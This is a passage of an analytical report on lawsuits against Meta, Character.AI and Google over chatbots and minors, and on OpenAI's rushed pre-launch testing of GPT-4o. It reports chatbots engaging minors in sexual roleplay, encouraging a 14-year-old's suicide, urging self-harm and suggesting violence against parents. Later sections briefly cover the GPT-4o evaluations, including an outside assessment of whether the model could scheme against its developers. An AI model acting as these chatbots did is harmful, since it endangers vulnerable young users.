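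In an email that is undated in the published extracts, Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". The email is first-hand evidence that a very senior executive thought Meta's approach unwise. But Clegg was making a prediction, and the quoted lines contain no data on what teenagers were doing.

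Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

### Did Zuckerberg block the curbs?

The story spread under the Reuters headline *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, which attributed the claim to a court filing. Aaj News wrongly changed the attribution to "court says". The state's lawyers had made the claim, and no judge had ruled on it. They argued in the filing that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to set reasonable limits on sexually exploitative conversations with children.

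Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He said even those documents clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romance.

The two sides were largely talking about different limits:

| Limit | Zuckerberg's reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|
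| No adult romance with a chatbot playing a minor | In favour | An unnamed employee relaying his view |
| No explicit talk with minors | In favour for "at least younger teens" | The same employee |
| No romance with minors, even if it is not explicit | None quoted, though staff were building such chatbots | Two employees discussing the work |
| Parental controls to switch off the AI features | Against | An employee repeating what the generative AI group's leaders said |
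| Restrictions on sexual talk with adults | Wanted them looser | A meeting summary |

The Reuters headline is best supported on parental controls. Engadget made that narrower claim in its headline, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, and noted that he had also opposed explicit conversations with minors. The messages support Meta on chatbots that play minors, because Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis, but a reader who saw only the Reuters headline would probably assume the opposite.

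Stone's summary is also slightly too generous to Zuckerberg. The February message referred to "at least younger teens". Zuckerberg may have meant the ban as a minimum that staff could extend to everyone under 18, or he may have been willing to let 16- and 17-year-olds have explicit conversations. In the comments that Reuters quoted, Stone did not address the difference between his summary and the message.

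Meta can't easily reject the March message just because it is second-hand, since Stone treated another second-hand message as clear proof of what Zuckerberg had directed. Meta could still argue that the March account is less reliable because it passed through more people, or that the generative AI managers used Zuckerberg's name to win an argument. Zuckerberg's own messages or testimony would be better evidence than either account.

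Reuters reported in its opening sentence that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Minors did have access, and it would be surprising if the chief executive had known nothing about it, but none of the quoted messages shows him approving it.

The messages suggest that Zuckerberg wanted a less restricted product than his safety staff did, but accepted some limits involving minors. This fits Horwitz's report, based on accounts from anonymous employees, that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for making the companions too cautious.

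The messages also make it harder to believe Meta's explanation that the rulebook's passages on children were an error. In the February message, the limit was "explicit" conversation, much as in the rulebook, and by March staff were building romance chatbots for users under 18. This evidence is circumstantial because none of the quoted messages mentions the rulebook.

In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots and reported that the bots would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age, according to the Reuters report. If the February message was accurate, Meta had failed for more than a year to enforce limits that Zuckerberg wanted. A Meta spokesperson denied to the *Journal* that the company had overlooked protections for young people, Engadget reported.

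### Meta removes teenagers' access to AI characters

The week before the messages became public, Meta announced that it would block teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until it had built a new version. Communicate reported that Meta would identify teenagers by the birthdates they had given and by software that predicts a user's age.

In a statement to Engadget, Meta linked the pause to parental controls. It had announced in October 2025 that it was building tools to give parents more control over their teenagers' use of AI characters, and it said access would stay off until the updated version was ready. According to the March 2024 exchange, Meta had earlier refused to build controls of this kind. Parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, but this did not let them turn the chatbots off.

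The pause came shortly before the trial and after months of criticism from reporters and senators, so it is hard to tell which pressure mattered most. The pause does not prove that Meta accepted the state's account of what happened in 2024.

Meta did not replace the characters with a new version at the time. Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the general assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and the company's virtual-reality headsets. The leaked rulebook had covered Meta AI as well as the characters. Removing the characters took away the chatbots most obviously designed for companionship, but teenagers' safety still depended on the rules for the assistant and how well Meta enforced them.

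### What the jury decided, and whether it heard about chatbots

Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the trial into two phases. In the first, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury decided whether Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. In the second, in May, Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares.

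Donald Migliori, a lawyer for the state, told jurors in his opening statement that Meta knew young people's safety was not its priority but told the public otherwise. Meta argued that it had disclosed the risks. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users, as Novak Jones reported for Reuters.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury reached its $375 million penalty. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because they were not properly informed of its alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. For comparison, an expert testified that an average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram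 each month between 2018 and 2024.

This method of counting did not separate chatbots from anything else on the platforms. Jurors could have reached the same total whether or not they considered sexual conversations with chatbots to be one of the risks that Meta failed to disclose.

The jury very probably heard some evidence about Meta's internal chatbot tests. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert witness, cited tests in which Meta's chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The judgment cites testimony that McCoy gave on 12 and 13 February, during the jury phase. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) appeared three days later. Reporters could follow the trial online through Courtroom View Network's *State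 of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), which covered only proceedings in front of the jury. The conclusion that jurors heard about the tests rests on these details rather than on a transcript of the testimony.

NYU Tandon's headline about the tests suggests that children were using the chatbots that failed, while Axios' describes an unreleased product. Companies test products before release partly to find such failures, so a bad result doesn't by itself show wrongdoing. It would be more damaging if Meta had released the same system without fixing it, or had assured parents that similar chatbots were safe while knowing about these results. The 67% figure is a maximum, not the failure rate for all of the tests.

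It is less clear whether the jury saw the 2024 messages. They were in the court file before the trial began, but lawyers do not necessarily show jurors everything in the file. Published accounts do not establish that jurors read the exchanges about Zuckerberg, so the verdict cannot settle the dispute over his role.

### What the judge found about chatbots

Biedscheid issued his judgment on 6 August 2026. He found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico and amounted to a public nuisance. Most of the 68-page judgment deals with addictive features, the recommendation of children's accounts to adults, sextortion and the strain on schools and police. Only four of its 201 numbered paragraphs mention chatbots.

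One of the four is Biedscheid's finding of fact that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified on 7 May about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and about the dangers for users under 18. The jury had finished its work by then and did not hear this testimony.

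The finding puts part of the case against Meta's chatbots at the top of the scale of evidence, but it is narrow. Biedscheid did not estimate how many children had sexualised conversations with the chatbots or name a child they had harmed. He relied on McCoy's testimony about features such as autoplay and endless scroll, but did not cite his evidence about the chatbot tests. He also did not mention Zuckerberg or the 2024 messages in the judgment.

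In two more paragraphs, Biedscheid rejected one of Meta's arguments. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining that adolescents often get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet when it discussed chatbots, he wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as instructed. He concluded that Meta should have expected users to misuse chatbots in ways that could harm themselves or others. Other plaintiffs may find this reasoning useful, because companies often respond to product-liability claims by arguing that the user misused the product. However, a state trial judge's reasoning does not bind other courts, and Biedscheid was not deciding an individual injury claim.

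### What Meta's chatbots may no longer do in New Mexico

Under the fourth paragraph, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a sexualised or romantic interaction with anyone under 18.

The second order covers the product that Sinha and Davis had objected to in January 2024. The first order goes further than the limit attributed to Zuckerberg the following month, because it bans romance as well as explicit talk and protects older teenagers as well as younger ones. It resembles the revised guidelines that leaked in September 2025, which barred romantic roleplay with minors. But Meta could change its guidelines at any time, whereas the state can go back to court if Meta breaks the order. The order also requires Meta to prevent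 the conversations, so a poorly enforced rule against them would not be enough.

If "discuss" is read literally, the order would stop an adult from talking to a chatbot about abuse they suffered as a child, or a parent from asking one for advice about a teenager's relationship. Biedscheid probably did not intend this, but the judgment, unlike the leaked guidelines, makes no exception for information about abuse.

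Enforcement will also depend on whether Meta knows how old its users are. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe for adolescents. But he concluded that a federal law on children's online privacy prevented him from ordering Meta to collect personal data from young children, even to check their ages. He instead adopted Meta's proposed measures, which he described as "far from ideal or sufficient". If Meta believes that someone is under 18 but cannot estimate a precise age, it must treat them as a minor until they prove otherwise. A teenager whom Meta's systems mistake for an adult could still get past the restrictions on minors.

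The orders may leave a larger gap on WhatsApp. Biedscheid limited them to Facebook and Instagram because WhatsApp does not recommend strangers or content to its users. That reasoning makes sense for predators who find children through recommendations, but a chatbot can have a sexual conversation with a teenager without recommending anyone. Meta AI is available on WhatsApp, and Biedscheid does not explain in the judgment why a conversation forbidden on Instagram should be allowed there.

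The judge refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms, partly because such orders could violate the First Amendment or Section 230, and partly because Meta's competitors could keep using the same features. He did not discuss either law in his orders on chatbots, perhaps because a chatbot's replies are not other users' posts, though he did not give this reason. Meta could argue on appeal that a ban on romantic conversation restricts speech.

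### The money, the supervision and the appeal

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, in addition to the jury's $375 million, for a total of $942 million. Of the new money, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The rest will pay for prevention, referrals and running the programme. Biedscheid cut the state expert's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the amount further because other social media companies shared responsibility. He set aside none of the money for harm from chatbots.

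Meta's other obligations also last for five years. They include a limit of 90 hours a month on each minor's combined use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications at night and during school hours, and more prominent information about risks. Twice a year, Meta must file a public report on its progress with every measure, including the chatbot restrictions. Outsiders could use these reports to follow what the company is doing about chatbots, though Meta will write them itself.

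The state had asked for an independent child-safety monitor. Judge Biedscheid refused because he found the proposal too vague about what the monitor would check and what standards would apply. The state can instead check Meta's compliance, or ask another agency to do so, and return to court if it finds a violation. He left open the possibility of appointing a monitor for a particular requirement if disputes about it became frequent.

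Meta said it would appeal the March verdict, as News From The States reported, and it said the same about the August judgment. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reported that the new safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The five-year period began on the day of the judgment, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses. Meta's first progress report is due on 31 December 2026, unless an appeal has paused the period by then.

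## What did the suits against Character.AI and Google bring to light?

Families' lawsuits against Character.AI and Google have made public many conversations between teenagers and chatbots, but very little of what either company wrote privately about the risks. The families settled before trial, unlike New Mexico in its case against Meta, and redactions hide most of the internal evidence in the court file. A later lawsuit by Kentucky has revealed a little more.

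### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, started using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Over the following months he became withdrawn, quit his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen what she would say if he came home to her right then. The chatbot encouraged him to, and he died by suicide shortly afterwards, aged 14.

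His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She named Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She later dropped Alphabet from the suit. She brought product-liability claims over the app's design and lack of warnings, along with claims of negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. As part of the deception claim, she alleged that chatbots insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists.

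Much of this account is Garcia's own allegation. The chat messages are stronger evidence, and she attached sexually explicit examples to her complaint. Many of the main court papers are easy to find because she submitted them to a Senate subcommittee with *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). But the chat exhibits don't show what anyone at the company knew about the chatbots' messages.

In December 2024, two more families, both from Texas, sued the same defendants in a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). One family alleged that its teenager began harming himself after a chatbot suggested it. Other chatbots allegedly told him that his parents' limits on screen time were child abuse and could justify killing them, according to Futurism's *On Deaf Ears*.

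### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. On 21 May 2025 she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others proceed. A ruling at that stage does not decide whether the app harmed Sewell or whether Google knew it was dangerous.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she thought it had made little effort to do so. It had compared its chatbots to video-game characters without explaining why the similarity mattered. Conway raised a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked in an earlier case, whether a human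 makes any expressive choice when a company leaves the decisions to an AI model. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the argument again later.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because Conway had just recognised that users have a right to receive speech, and a reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on whether a human chose the words.

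The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, to which product-liability law doesn't apply. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, but Conway separated the app from the words in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff said its design had distracted a driver. She held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and chatbots that typed "Uhm" to seem human. The app and its words are harder to separate for a chatbot than for a taxi app, because the company's design choices also shape the words. At trial, Garcia would have had to show that a design defect caused the death, not just that the chatbot had written something terrible.

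On the negligence claim, Conway held that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. That ruling gave Garcia good reason to look for internal warnings.

### Google's part

Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in August 2024 and licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Sewell had died five months earlier, so Garcia needed to show that Google was connected to the app before his death. Conway accepted two ways of doing this.

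Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", where the company's founders had worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA. She also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Google had supplied specialised computing from May 2023 in return for a note it could convert into shares, and Judge Conway thought this could count as substantial help. She also held that Google's alleged internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew of the wrongdoing.

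The allegation about Google's knowledge was weaker than it sounds. Conway described Google employees' concerns by quoting *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a published academic paper. An employee's warning that people may read too much into a language model's words is not a report that a particular company's chatbots are having sexual conversations with children.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported Google's argument that it had "no role" in the suicide and "does not belong in the case". Shazeer supported part of this defence in a sworn declaration, saying that Character.AI's model contained none of Google's code, data or trade secrets, and that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the company's computing until March 2023. But Sewell joined in April and Google's contract began in May, so Google was a supplier for nearly all the time he used the app.

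### What was already public

Some of the most quoted evidence about the founders' attitude to risk comes from podcasts. Shazeer said in one interview that they wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things* quotes another remark, in which he said the aim was to release something and let users decide what it was good for. He later confirmed under oath that he was the speaker in the interviews Garcia's lawyers cited. The remarks are therefore authentic, but they were public before the lawsuit. They show that he was in a hurry, as startup founders often are, and neither mentions children or suicide.

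Google's reluctance to release LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot, is also known mainly from the press. Garcia alleged that the founders asked to release it in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Harrison Dupré attributes a similar account to *The Wall Street Journal*. No Google memo recording the decision has become public through the case.

Shazeer's lawyers said that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure, and he swore in a declaration that he had seen an opportunity to advance the industry. He had also complained in an interview that Google would "move too slow". That doesn't necessarily contradict his declaration, because large companies can be slow for reasons other than safety. But if Google had delayed the chatbot over safety, it would be hard to separate leaving over the slow pace from leaving over the safety policies.

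Garcia's lawyers also filed a declaration from Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until it fired her in December 2020. She swore that she and her co-authors had warned colleagues of "extreme harms" from applications that convincingly imitate people, a warning they also published in the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. Gebru left before Google reportedly refused to release LaMDA and before Character.AI existed, so she could not testify first-hand about either company's later decisions. Futurism reported that other Google researchers had also warned publicly of self-harm and violence, in a paper published months before the $2.7 billion deal.

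Two press accounts describe internal evidence. The Information's *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety* reported that employees at Character.AI worried about the effect on children. Its reporters saw messages from September 2024 in which the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that growth had slowed partly because of the back-to-school season. The messages, sent seven months after Sewell's death, suggest he knew that many users were students, though some could have been at university.

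The other account could matter more but is much less reliable. Google warned Character.AI in early 2024 that it might remove the app from its store over safety concerns, according to TBPN Digest (2025), an online summary that appears to draw on The Information's article. Such a warning would show that Google knew of problems with this particular product, possibly while Sewell was still alive. No public filing in the case confirms it.

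### What discovery produced

Conway's ruling allowed two kinds of discovery. The case against Character.AI and Google moved on to ordinary discovery, with a deadline of 4 May 2026. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally because they had done no business there, and Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on this point. To keep the founders in the case, Garcia had to show that the company was their "alter ego", with no real existence of its own, so the dispute was largely about who had controlled and financed the company.

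By 19 August 2025, Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents. Both founders then gave depositions, which Garcia's lawyers cited in a brief on 8 September. They also cited the company's pitch to investors, Shazeer's employment agreement with Google, the licence that Google bought, and spreadsheets of Sewell's chats. These are the internal papers that Garcia had sued to get, but the public version of the brief is full of gaps:

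| Subject | What the public can read | What is redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer's reasons for leaving Google | A podcast remark that Google would "move too slow" | His fuller explanation under oath |
| Google's safety team | He "recognized" something about its views | What he recognised |
| Character.AI's safeguards | "The platform lacked" | What it lacked |
| His agreement with Google | It placed restrictions on him when he left | The restrictions |
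| The 2024 deal with Google | He negotiated it and profited personally | How much he made |
| Sewell's last minutes | He sent the chatbot another message | The message, and Shazeer's comment on it |

The redactions cover almost everything in the brief that might show what Shazeer privately thought about the risks. The public can't tell how the redacted sentences end. They may say, for example, that the platform lacked age checks or a filter for sexual content. The readable parts don't quote any internal safety test or any memo in which an employee warned a manager about harm to users. Garcia did not claim to have such evidence when she sued. In an earlier filing, she wrote that she "anticipates finding in discovery" that the company had misrepresented the app's safety, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

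Her lawyers' summary of the hidden evidence cannot replace the evidence itself. They wrote that discovery had confirmed their allegations "in full" and described Shazeer as the majority shareholder and only director. Less than three weeks earlier, he had sworn that he became a minority shareholder in about March 2023 and that a partner from an investment firm joined the board soon afterwards. The two sides may have been describing different periods, but almost all of Sewell's use of the app came after the change.

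Garcia's lawyers found a message that Sewell sent minutes before he died, and called it the most significant evidence so far that the chatbot had caused his death. Garcia told senators that she had not been allowed to see it because Character.AI claimed that his final messages were confidential "trade secrets". At the same hearing, another mother said that the company had pressed her family to use private arbitration and was fighting to keep their lawsuit out of public view. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published her testimony.

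### The company's defence and its ban on chats with minors

After Conway's ruling, Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety and wanted to provide an "engaging and safe" space, according to the Free Speech Center. Its lawyers warned that denying chatbots First Amendment protection could have a chilling effect on the AI industry.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company would first limit these conversations to two hours, then end them by 25 November. Character.AI also introduced a system for checking ages. The ban went further than Meta's revised guidelines, which still let chatbots talk to teenagers.

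The company said it was setting a precedent that put teenagers' safety first. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive since June 2025, denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that the company had kept the design features that encourage emotional dependence, which can affect adults too. The families' lawyers worried about teenagers who already depended on the chatbots and would suddenly lose them.

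The ban does not prove that the earlier product was defective, and American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove an earlier defect, because this might discourage companies from making them. Plaintiffs can sometimes use an improvement to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it, though Character.AI would have found feasibility hard to dispute after November 2025.

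### The settlements and the fee dispute

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the court filings described a settlement "in principle" and contained no admission of liability or details of the terms. The cases included the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a running list of its reports on the case.

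The settlements came four months before the discovery deadline in Garcia's case and a month after the two sides argued over whether Shazeer should remain a defendant. Google never had to explain at trial what its staff knew about Character.AI. An outsider could still ask a judge to unseal the redacted exhibits, but documents that nobody filed are likely to stay hidden.

Law360's summaries of a dispute over legal fees from Garcia's settlement give neither the size of the settlement nor any new information from inside Character.AI or Google. In February 2026, an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the fees and complained that it had been kept uninformed about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and a judge ordered the firm to submit documents to support them. Those documents would concern the firm's right to be paid rather than the safety of the chatbots.

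### Kentucky, Pennsylvania and the bankruptcy

Kentucky has so far disclosed more than any other state that has sued Character.AI. On 7 October 2026, its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version of the state's complaint. IT之家's *聊天机器人怂恿用户自残、挨饿，Character.AI遭肯塔基州指控“产品存在缺陷”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, describes chats from 2025 in which one chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was upset about their appearance and gave them dangerous weight-loss advice, and another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky did not give the ages of all the users but alleged that at least some were children.

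The complaint also quotes a March 2025 message to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had been abusive and had urged suicide. This is better evidence of what the company knew than the chats are, because the user told the company about the problem directly. It doesn't show that a senior manager read the message, but Garcia had sued five months earlier, so the company already had good reason to take such reports seriously.

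In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the alleged behaviour and noted that Character.AI had since added safety measures. That is mildly reassuring, although one reporter's test cannot rule out failures that affect a small share of conversations. In response to Kentucky's filing, Google's spokesperson repeated that Google had not helped develop Character.AI's products.

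Pennsylvania filed its own complaint in May 2026. The court file names Character.AI, although one online tracker of AI lawsuits lists it as a case against OpenAI, so the complaint is not evidence about ChatGPT.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's filing. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court about safety and privacy problems that any sale of the company would have to address. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a post on a small news site, they cited a figure from Kentucky's complaint of more than 21.6 million US accounts, which came from the company's own records.

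According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the coalition had 40 members, and several of their states had been investigating the company since Garcia sued. The investigation identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, which is the states' assessment, not a court finding. The attorneys general also noted that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete. A buyer could reverse them, whereas Meta is under a court order in New Mexico.

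In November 2026, 42 state attorneys general tried to stop Character.AI from selling its users' chat histories, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Officials told the court that the histories include explicit conversations with children, Bell (2026) reported in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*. The company proposed the sale after telling Garcia that her son's last messages were too confidential for her to read.

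Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but states can usually keep enforcing consumer-protection law, even if they can't immediately collect any money they win. So Kentucky's case may be the best remaining chance to see Character.AI's internal records, as long as the bankruptcy court makes any buyer preserve them.

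## How was GPT-4o tested before its launch, and how much was the testing shortened?

OpenAI ran its final tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week in May 2024, but other testing had begun in early March. None of the original reporting describes a longer schedule that the week replaced, so outsiders can't say how much time the testers lost. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made in lawsuits over users' suicides. People familiar with the launch told reporters it was rushed, an OpenAI representative confirmed part of their account, and the company later published its test results. The public knows far less about how Character.AI tested its chatbots.

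### The week before the launch

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders.

The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks before release. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks, which it defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. One user's suicide would not meet that definition.

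Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, although employees complained. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the model. One person complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI would have had a launch to celebrate whatever the tests found. A representative of its preparedness team told the *Post* anonymously that employees expected the model to pass and that OpenAI had a fallback plan. In April, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. Still, the early invitation suggests that leaders regarded the result as a formality, which dismayed many employees.

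The representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". His team had held practice runs in the preceding weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The limited time for analysis may be a more serious concession than the single week of testing, because practice runs can speed up the tests but don't help advisers interpret unexpected results.

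OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The company also committed to allowing more time in future. Held and the critics could both be right, because a team can run every planned test and still have too little time to investigate the results.

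In October 2024, *Fortune* published a harsher account, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). An anonymous source told the reporters that teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the deadline. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change. According to the reporters' sources, OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, whose developer conference opened on 14 May. *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported parts of this timeline, and the *Fortune* reporters confirmed them with several sources of their own.

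The difference between a week and nine days is small, and the two figures may cover slightly different work. The accounts conflict more seriously over whether the testers finished. The representative told the *Post* that they had, but Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by the launch and had relied on the safety team's preliminary view that GPT-4o was safe. A dated test log would probably show which account is right.

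OpenAI told *Fortune* that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the account of its own representative, who said the team knew in April that the timing would be tight and planned around the launch date.

### What the system card adds

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a longer timetable for safety testing than the single week that the press reports alone might suggest. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what risks it found. OpenAI dated this one 8 August, almost three months after the launch and a few weeks after the *Post* article, so the company had a reason to emphasise how much testing it had done.

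More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into behaving badly, worked on GPT-4o from early March until late June. They spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The work had four phases:

- Ten people tried early versions, one exchange at a time.
- Thirty tested versions with early safeguards, partly in longer conversations.
- Sixty-five tested improved safeguards, again in longer conversations.
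- Sixty-five tested near-final versions by talking to the model through its iPhone app.

The red teaming therefore started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. OpenAI did not date the phases, so it is unclear which ones were complete by 13 May.

OpenAI first released GPT-4o with text output only and kept testing the voice features it had held back, so continuing to test after the launch was less reckless than it looks. But this also weakens the system card as a defence of the May launch. OpenAI wrote that the card focused on speech, so the four months of red teaming don't show that anyone tested the text chatbot for that long. For text and images, the company reported no risks beyond those it had described for earlier versions of GPT-4.

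OpenAI also wrote that it had run the severe-risk evaluations throughout training and development, including "a final sweep before model launch". The week of testing reported in the *Post* was probably this final sweep. That would fit the fallback plan, which depended on the team having already tested an earlier version.

The severe-risk evaluations covered four categories:

| Risk | Main test | Result | Rating |
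|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, no college tasks and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Biological and other weapons | Experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4o's help | 69% on a separate automated test of practical knowledge | Low |
| Persuasion | Effects on people's political views, compared with those of human writers and speakers | Text beat the human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons but not overall; voice was less persuasive than people | Borderline medium for text, low for voice |
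| Autonomy | Tasks such as loading an AI model onto a cloud server | No task completed in 100 trials, though it managed some steps | Low |

GPT-4o was rated medium overall because a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model rated high until safeguards had lowered its rating to medium.

Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested the model. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks autonomously. Apollo thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results. Both did this work after the text launch, so their findings could not have delayed it. The timing did not necessarily break OpenAI's policy. According to the *Post*, the framework called for outside auditors only if the risks were high enough.

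### The disputed persuasion rating

After the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told others at the company that the model's risk might be high, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. If the researcher was right, OpenAI's own framework should have kept it from releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and that medium was correct, which confirmed that the higher ratings existed. A flaw is plausible, since the original text score only just reached medium and persuasion is hard to measure. But OpenAI did not give *Fortune* enough detail about the flaw for an outsider to check the claim.

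The company also argued that it could be confident in its assessment because hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is a poor argument about persuasion, because a user whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may not notice any harm, let alone report it.

Persuasion is the closest of the four categories to what the families allege, but even if a high rating were correct, it would not prove that OpenAI had missed a danger to suicidal users. In the voice study, for example, more than 3,800 people heard a political message or talked to the model, and researchers checked their opinions again a week later. The study measured whether an unfamiliar speaker could change someone's political views, so it is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects a user who confides in it for months and starts to believe what it says about their life.

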